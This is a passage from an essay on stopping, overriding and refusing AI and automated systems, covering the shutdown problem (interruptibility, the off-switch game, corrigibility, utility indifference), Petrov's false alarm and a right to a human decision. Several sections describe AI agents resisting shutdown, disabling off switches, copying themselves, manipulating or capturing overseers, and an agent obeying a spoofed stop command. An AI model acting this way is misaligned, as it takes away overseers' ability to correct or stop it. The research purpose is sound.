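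Perez saw the central dispute as one over whose knowledge should count. Anthropic knew its model best but was selling it, while the officials had no commercial stake but may have misunderstood what they had seen. No law specified how to settle the disagreement. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

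The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that foreign users could obtain dangerous hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Aviation regulators similarly grounded the 737 MAX before establishing why it had crashed. But they were responding to two crashes, and they later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

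Anthropic got its models back into service in a similar way. It trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method the government had identified. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned worldwide the next day. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of return, in stages and conditional on evidence.

### When stopping does harm

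The government gave users no warning or transition period, and the shutdown hurt cyber-defenders who relied on the models, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. Some of the damage may last longer than the order did. An article in Lawfare argues that the episode made users around the world lose trust in American AI, and notes that a Japanese company advertised its model as free of "the risk of export controls".

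A six-month ban on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout also had lasting costs. A court blocked it for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a second ban that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous even when the people who do it follow their instructions. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut down its engine, following railway instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, someone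 who halts an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave the records in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

The wrong person may also give the order to stop. Perez describes a stranger who changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down. It complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Perez wants systems to check who is giving a stop command and whether that person is entitled to. Perez also proposes that emergency government orders include officials' reasons, expire unless renewed, and specify the conditions for restarting.

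Precautions against wrongful stops can also prevent necessary ones. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

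## When an AI agent has reason to accept being switched off

A stop mechanism outside the model works only as long as the agent doesn't bypass it. Unlike an escalator, an AI agent with access to tools may have both the means and a reason to bypass its stop mechanism. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found in *ShutdownMod* (2026) that some current language models resisted shutdown in tests. Researchers have proposed several ways to design an agent that has no reason to resist.

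### Why avoiding a stop can pay

Suppose the benefits office gives an agent the goal of recovering as much overpaid money as possible. If a caseworker switches it off at noon, it recovers nothing in the afternoon. Keeping the caseworker away from the switch would therefore serve the agent's goal, even though nobody designed it to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

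An agent's incentive to resist being switched off matters only if the agent can act on it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know people can shut it down and couldn't stop them. A more capable agent might disable the off switch, talk people out of using it or copy itself to another server. Thornley points out that saying such an agent "wants" or "knows" something need only mean that it acts as if it did.

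In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals, and this usually means avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Developers do not pick an agent's goal at random, though they may not get the one they intended.

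### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid interruption from experience, without planning anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go outside, carrying boxes earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors and sort, although the owner only meant to keep it dry.

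Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a different policy, such as standing still. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

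Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which pays a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among all the actions available next
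- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action the agent actually takes next

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. An interruption changes which action the agent takes next, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by going back and forth between two rooms, or 0.9 by staying in the first. If *γ* is 0.5, going back and forth is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. Now suppose that operators interrupt the agent at least half the time it is in the second room, forcing it to take an action that earns no reward. Going back and forth is then worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values going back and forth at 2 and keeps entering the second room. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa.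 After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate using an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operators forced on it.

Researchers at DeepMind tested the prediction on a simple grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The short route to a goal crossed a square that stopped the agent half the time. A longer route crossed a button that disabled these interruptions. One algorithm, which like Sarsa learns from its own actual behaviour, learned to use the button. Another, based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced instead of the action the algorithm had proposed.

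The guarantee depends on the button sometimes failing while the agent learns. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it could not do if the button always worked. The button's reliability therefore approaches 100 per cent only as the number of steps grows without limit. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, although designers could choose a schedule with fewer failures. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible actions during learning.

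The guarantee also does not cover every kind of agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that it does not naturally extend to groups, because agents may learn from one another's interruptions. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues list as not safely interruptible without modification.

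An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare for a stop, for example by leaving its work in a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong think planned interruptions may need a completely different solution. Their agent also learns nothing from somebody wanting it to stop, which may be good evidence that it was doing something wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats that evidence as the agent's reason for accepting a stop. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person can tell whether *U* is positive or negative, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot aims to do what is best for the person and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth the average of *U* weighted by those probabilities, written E[*U*]. It can switch itself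 off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. A robot that does not defer can get only the better of E[*U*] and 0. The gain from deferring is the difference:

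gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
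| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 3.2 by deferring, which equals the expected harm that the person prevents. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would get 10 by acting and at most 10 by deferring. So an agent that is certain of its goal, and of how the action serves it, gains nothing by deferring, and does worse on average if there is any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake.

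If the person errs in either direction with probability *e*, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e*, or 6 − 9.2*e*. This exceeds the 2.8 expected from acting without deferring only while *e* is below about 0.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

A tired reviewer mostly errs by approving too much. If the reviewer allows every good action but also lets through a share *m* of the bad ones, deferring yields 6 − 3.2*m*. When the reviewer approves everything, this falls to 2.8, the same as acting without asking. The robot then has no reason to avoid the reviewer, but even the smallest loss from waiting would make it better to go ahead. If the reviewer missed bad actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 per cent of the time, deferring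 would gain only about 0.4 over acting without asking. Even that gain would disappear if the reviewer also stopped more than about 7 per cent of the good actions. Approval fatigue therefore lets harmful actions through and also weakens the agent's reason to ask.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot defers readily but cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding uncertainty beyond that made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

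Their model also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. If it could find out from the person's e-mails, it might do better by disabling the switch, reading them and then deciding for itself. The person may also know less than the robot about what the action would do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such private information, and warns that an agent might avoid shutdown to maximise a payoff that leaves out some of what the person cares about.

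### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already objected in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent's uncertainty doesn't help if its programmers are wrong about what it should be trying to find out. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to learn which, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because their objection would not change its definition of success.

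Soares and colleagues wanted agents that let people correct even mistakes like this. An agent is *corrigible* if it tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell the programmers. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

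Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it reason to accept being switched off, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent expects 10 from finishing its work, and there is an even chance that someone will press the off button first. If the reward for shutdown is 2, the agent expects 6, so it would gain by giving up 1 to block the button and get 9. If the reward is 20, it would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. It gains nothing either way only if the reward is exactly 10. But the right figure changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that started out indifferent would resist shutdown if its prospects improved, for example after winning the lottery.

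*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea of making an AI indifferent to being shut down. Its example is a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designers add a compensating amount to the agent's utility and adjust it continually, so that the agent always expects as much utility from shutdown as from carrying on. The agent will then give up nothing to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, and it does shut down if somebody presses it.

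Unfortunately, the agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure the machines stop when someone presses the button.

An agent compensated for being switched off also has an incentive to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then expects 10 when the button is unpressed, and the compensation guarantees it the same amount when the arm presses the button. An agent without access to its button might instead misbehave whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button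 for it.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution. They also pointed out that shutting down may be hard to define for an agent that is constructing a building, since stopping abruptly could endanger people nearby.

### What the person has to do

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a related property by how the agent and the person behave together. Their example is a chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Three conditions make an agent *shutdown instructable*:

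- **Obedience.** It shuts down, along with any agents it has created, whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance.** The person asks for shutdown whenever, judging by what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting it down would, on average, leave the person no worse off than a neutral baseline.

A disobedient chatbot could open a new window when the person closes the old one. The vigilance condition rules out a chatbot that would obey but talks the person out of closing the window. The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If an agent in the benefits office were the only system able to pay claimants, a sensible caseworker would never switch it off, however badly it behaved.

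When all three conditions hold, the person can expect an outcome at least as good as the baseline, because the agent continues only when continuing looks no worse than stopping, and stopping is at least neutral. The agent can still manipulate people in some cases. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

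The proof relies on the usability premise when it requires vigilance, meaning that the person must ask for shutdown every time it is needed. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each file will not do that. Someone who always asked for shutdown would satisfy the condition but would get no work out of the agent. An agent can make vigilance easier by explaining its plans, so Carey and Everitt treat instructability as a property of the agent and a particular person together.

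An agent has *shutdown alignment* if it stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This could produce good outcomes with less supervision. But such an agent may manipulate people and ignore their instructions, as long as it correctly works out when stopping is best for them. It therefore fails a person who wants it to obey. The control premise is about this difference, since a process can serve people well without being under their control.

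Carey and Everitt found that utility indifference and two other existing methods guarantee instructability only under strong assumptions. Their own method requires the agent to satisfy the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution directly would require knowing what the person truly values. They acknowledge that designers who knew those values could build an agent to pursue them and would have much less need for a switch.

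### Giving up some preferences

Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is hard. Under seemingly innocuous conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later, although useful work often takes patience.

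The theorems also suggest where to look for a solution, because an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley has since proposed dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two outcomes if it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. For example, a person may have no preference between careers in law and music, and still have none if the music career paid an extra $100 a year. If the person were indifferent between the two careers, the extra $100 would make them prefer music.

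Under Thornley's proposal, an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent in the benefits office would rather recover $500 by noon than $300 by noon, but has no preference between $500 by noon and $900 by five o'clock. Blocking the switch would only replace a short run with a long one, so the agent would have no reason to give anything up to do it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for preference gaps of this general kind, combined with uncertainty about what people want.

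Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines to collect coins on a grid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that the training worked but argues that it makes agents less useful. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent has two steps before the game ends but can press a button to gain three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. Cullen's agents choose the short and long games equally often, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand coins. The loss of usefulness should be small where people decide how long an agent runs, and larger where the agent must keep itself running to finish a job.

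### Whether agents would resist a request

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest, because the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to comply.

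With the numbers from the off-switch game, an order to stop from a reviewer who errs 10 per cent of the time raises the probability that the action is harmful from 40 to about 86 per cent, and lowers its expected value from 2.8 to about −5.4. If the reviewer errs 40 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 50 per cent. The action is then still worth +1 on average, so an agent going by the evidence alone would carry on. Thorstad's reply therefore depends, as the off-switch game does, on people usually being right.

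Thorstad also answers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their result assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that learning does not work that way, since someone who has learned not to steal will not take an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one.

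Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it is hard to design competent agents that would stop when asked before causing an existential catastrophe. An agent that would stop in that situation could easily still ignore a caseworker's request to pause some deductions, particularly if it had learned that such requests were often mistaken.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a benevolent goal may not make an agent accept being overruled. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, people's power to override it can only make success less likely, whatever the goal is. An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to kill people, but it may have a reason to make sure they never use the override. It could do this without harming anyone, for example by becoming indispensable or influencing the people in charge.

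Even if influencing the officials did harm them, the harm would barely change the total under a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. Suppose an agent serves five million claimants and 12 officials can stop it. Capturing those officials would directly affect the welfare of about one person in 400,000. Clark concludes that such a goal gives the officials little protection.

Clark's argument shows that an agent has an incentive, but not that this incentive would outweigh the agent's other reasons. The argument also doesn't apply to several kinds of agent. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer, as in the off-switch game. Thornley's agents are also excluded, because they lack the complete preferences that the argument assumes. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in practice. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes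 also has a reason to preserve their power to stop it, though that reason is much weaker if they approve whatever it proposes.

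## Refusing to take part in an automated process

People who cannot stop a process can sometimes still refuse it. *Refusal* means declining, for a reason, to take part in a process or be subject to it. Suppose a caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office will not sign a debt because the program averaged the claimant's income. The caseworker has not interrupted the program, which keeps running, or overridden it, which would mean replacing its decision with another, such as a smaller debt. Refusal also differs from an *appeal*, in which a claimant asks for a new decision and so accepts that somebody has the power to make one. Claimants can also *exit* by giving up the benefit, which lets them escape the process without having to object to anything.

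A caseworker can hold back a debt letter by refusing to sign it only if the system needs that signature to send the letter, an arrangement called "human in the loop". In a "human on the loop" system, letters go out unless the caseworker intervenes, so a caseworker who refuses to work on the list of letters lets them all through.

### Operators, claimants and workers

A person can refuse in practice only if they know about the process, have an alternative to it and will not be ruined for declining. Operators also need the authority to decline. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that the agency of the person a decision is about matters as well as the operator's. That person needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its role and have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

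Operators often lack the authority to depart from an automated process. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on a waiting list after an airline's algorithm overbooked his flight. The staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list, regardless of anyone's circumstances, because they could do little except follow the procedure.

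Other operators have the authority to refuse but face extra work and scrutiny if they do. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment claims, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a referee who agreed with a draft would sign and issue it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Such an investigation might well expose faults in the tool, but a referee with five minutes for each case has a reason to avoid one. The agency could reduce this pressure by also investigating a sample of the drafts that referees accept.

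Claimants are more likely to lack knowledge of the process or an alternative to it. The Robodebt recipients who confirmed an employer's total did not know that the system would average it. Even a claimant who knew could hardly refuse to be assessed while relying on the benefit to pay the rent.

Workers may understand what a system is doing and still have no other way to do the job. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers who collect the items for an order rely on an algorithm to plot their route, and a worker who distrusts the route cannot work out a better one.

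Many workers therefore evade a system instead of openly refusing. In 2015, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues reported that Uber drivers had 15 seconds to accept a ride and could lose access to the app if they turned down too many. Some drivers avoided requests without declining them, for example by parking among other drivers' cars. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson later described drivers who arranged to log off together so that the apparent shortage would push up fares. Drivers who evade the system avoid the penalty, but the company doesn't learn from this what is wrong, and it can close the loophole once it notices. The drivers who logged off together had power that a single driver lacks. According to Guillaud, Aloisi complains that human oversight relies on isolated individuals and leaves out collective bodies.

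### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker near Moscow and a screen displayed the word "launch". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, saw the number of reported American missiles rise to five. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had apparently registered on the satellite as a missile's flame.

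*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that we can regard what Petrov did as disobedience, and asks whether military AI systems would permit it. But judging whether a warning was genuine was part of his job. The protocol told him to base that judgement on the computer readouts, as he recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and he departed from it by refusing to treat them as enough.

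Petrov had room to refuse because the system needed a person to validate the warning. He also had time to think, because the satellites had extended the possible warning from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, and no rule limited how long he could take. Radar operators, who did not depend on the satellites, told him they had registered no missiles. He knew the system well because he had worked on its software, which entered service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He was suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles.

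Even so, he put his confidence at only 50-50. He thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. He was later reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook, and believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. The system made refusal possible, but it was partly luck that someone willing to refuse was on duty.

A faster pipeline could have removed most of Petrov's chances to intervene. If the computer had treated every alert that passed its checks as confirmed, he would have had no confirmation to withhold. If it had merged satellite and radar data into one score, he might not have learned that the radar operators had seen nothing. A 30-second limit would have forced him to answer after the first reported launch, before he could know that only four more would follow.

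Petrov may not have prevented a war. In the *Los Angeles Times* article "Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50" (2015), the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin says that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, Petrov was one of several people who could have caught the error, and having several is safer than relying on one.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs an incident in June 1980 in which American officers had time and independent evidence but still found it hard to refuse to take part. A faulty 47-cent chip made displays show hundreds and then thousands of incoming missiles, while satellites and radars showed no attack. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Officers at every command post were soon convinced that the data were wrong, but a duty officer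 escalated the alarm to a conference of senior commanders, and it took 32 minutes to end the incident. The officers were following checklists that had no option for distrusting the system.

Better technology might mean fewer moments when someone has to refuse. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case that AI could make early warning more accurate, although it concludes that people cannot outsource nuclear decisions. Suppose a system produces one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 91 per cent would still be false. Officers would also have less experience of false alarms, and might be more willing to believe them.

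### When nobody can break the rule

Petrov could depart from his instructions because nothing physically made him follow them. Some technology removes that choice. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, describes how regulators came to see technology as a way to support legal rules or replace them. A speed camera supports the speed limit, while a car that cannot exceed the limit replaces it. Brownsword calls the second approach *technological management*.

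One of Brownsword's examples is a golf club that buys motorised carts. At first, members keep the carts off the greens out of respect for other players. When some members stop doing so, the club introduces penalties, and finally it buys carts that cannot drive onto a green. The greens are now safe, but Brownsword thinks the club has lost something. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a moral community, people try to do what is right because it is right.
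2. People can act on that commitment, and show it to others, only if they could also do wrong.
3. Technological management removes the option of doing wrong.
4. In the areas it covers, people therefore comply without any chance to act on the commitment or show it.
5. If it covers enough of life, the community loses a practice it needs in order to remain a moral one.

The second premise is too strong. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for a choice even if something would have prevented them from choosing otherwise. A golfer who would never drive on a green still stays off it out of respect, even if the cart can't drive onto it. But other people can no longer tell this golfer from one who would gladly tear up the grass, and new members never have to learn restraint. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument. The fifth premise is partly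 a prediction, and nobody has established how much technological management a community can absorb.

One objection is that some acts *should* be impossible. If a hospital pump cannot deliver a lethal dose by mistake, nurses have fewer chances to show care, but the gain to patients matters far more. Brownsword accepts that technological management has proper uses, and *Technological management and the rule of law* considers what conditions a moral community might set on it. One sensible condition is that a conscientious person could never have good reason to break the rule. The pump meets this condition, but a system that prevents speeding may not, because a driver taking an injured child to hospital may have a good reason to speed.

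A rule can also be unjust. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of technology, gives the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in 1955. If the bus had used technology to keep her out of that seat, she could not have refused to give it up.

The legal scholar Laurence Diver argues that refusal also needs time. In COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, Diver describes a gap between the text of a law and what people do about it. Somebody has to read the law, interpret it and act on it, so even under a tyranny there is at least a notional chance to disobey. Code can close this gap because the text of the program also carries out the rule. COHUBICOL's *Normative shortcuts and the hermeneutic singularity* adds that people need time to understand a rule before they can decide how to respond to it. Diver sees delay as one of the characteristics on which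 legal systems are built, and Diver (2021) lists it with choice, transparency, oversight and contestability as features that legitimate code needs.

Diver's argument has to allow for the harm that delay can cause. An official might reconsider a debt during a three-week wait, but the same wait before a first payment would leave a person without food money. Delaying decisions that take something away makes more sense than delaying decisions that provide help.

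### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. The argument is modeled on David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best, which may produce better decisions but for reasons that other citizens cannot assess.

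Danaher does not conclude that people should dismantle these systems. They are widespread and often hidden, and some do a great deal of good, for example by helping understaffed tax agencies find evasion. Human review would preserve participation, but only experts could review a complex system, so citizens would have to defer to them. People could use their own AI assistants to understand decisions, but Danaher notes that in teams of people and chess computers, strong players often did worse because they second-guessed the machine. No single solution seems sufficient, though Danaher allows that a combination might be.

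If refusal requires a reason, a decision that nobody understands is hard to refuse, though people often need to understand less than Danaher's argument suggests. Someone wrongly accused of hiding income can reply, "I earned nothing in March", without knowing anything about the program. A prediction is harder to answer. A person whom a model rates as likely to commit fraud next year has no fact to dispute yet, and would have to challenge the factors behind the score.

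### Prejudice and obstruction

Officials who can decline to impose a penalty may act on prejudice and spare only people like themselves. Danaher cites Tal Zarsky's suggestion that limiting discretion protects minorities, and that members of a privileged majority may distrust automation because they can no longer count on officials to favour them. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into code.

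Evidence from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania suggests that discretion can also reduce unfairness. Call workers there use an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault had made some scores wrong, and found that workers were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent. These workers had job experience and information beyond the score, whereas the professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment discriminated because they followed a biased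 AI. An office can look for prejudice by requiring a reason for each refusal and checking who benefits.

People can also use refusal to obstruct others. In 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused on religious grounds to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, who had a legal right to them. A court jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued the licences. An office can often excuse an objector by giving the case to someone else, but only if it has kept enough staff. It also matters what the person refuses to do, because a caseworker who will not impose a doubtful debt leaves the claimant no worse off, while a clerk who withholds a licence imposes personal beliefs on someone else.

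### A right to a human decision

Governments could guarantee an alternative for people who refuse a machine's decision by giving them a right to have a human decide. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some version of this right.

The case for a right to refuse automated processing often starts with errors that only a person caught. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to investigate. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so they reject the argument that machines should replace or assist people simply because people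 judge badly.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tells Taylor's story but argues against a general right. People design and train the machines, so every decision already has some human involvement. For the right to mean anything, it must require human judgement after the machine has classified the person. Huq then considers four possible justifications:

- **Accuracy.** For tasks that either could do, machines often make fewer errors overall than people.
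- **Participation and giving reasons.** Criminal defendants usually take part through lawyers, which suggests that the law values their choice of representative more than personal involvement.
- **The quality of the decision.** People may expect the state to give reasons and consider them individually, but Huq thinks this does not justify a general right to a human decision.
- **Wider social effects.** Harms beyond the individual case do not justify one either.

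Huq also warns that insisting on human judgement can do harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

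Huq's argument is strong against the claim that people are generally more accurate, but calibration describes groups of cases. If a perfectly calibrated program gives every flagged debt a 95 per cent chance of being real, one flagged claimant in 20 still owes nothing. Each of these claimants needs a way to present evidence the program did not have. A better program could accept the kinds of evidence its designers had anticipated, such as a missing payslip, but a person can also respond to a problem nobody foresaw, as the official did in Taylor's case.

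This supports a narrower right than the one Huq rejects. The office could let the program decide most cases and give a person the final say whenever a claimant offers a reason the program cannot assess. That person would need time to investigate and the authority to overrule the program. Otherwise, the claimant would just be refused by a person instead of a machine, someone like the airline staff, who could do little except follow the list.

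## Whether anyone is responsible for what nobody could stop

Nobody would blame the airline staff for a seating order that an algorithm set and they couldn't change. If nobody else could have changed it either, it may seem that nobody is responsible for it. That conclusion follows from the control premise, that people are responsible for a process only if they had a usable chance to intervene.

Being responsible can mean several things. Suppose the benefits office wrongly demands $900 from a claimant because of an error by a model that learns from past cases. To *blame* someone is to hold that they did wrong and deserve resentment or punishment. *Liability* is a legal duty to put things right, and it doesn't always depend on fault, so the office may have to refund the $900 even if everyone was careful. Somebody may also have a *duty to explain* to the claimant what happened and why. Santoni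 de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's duties to prevent harm.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. A person who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. In one example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to cover the distance, so the technician sees the hole 20 minutes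 late, and a command to stop takes another 20 minutes to arrive.

Learning machines, on this view, make such cases common:

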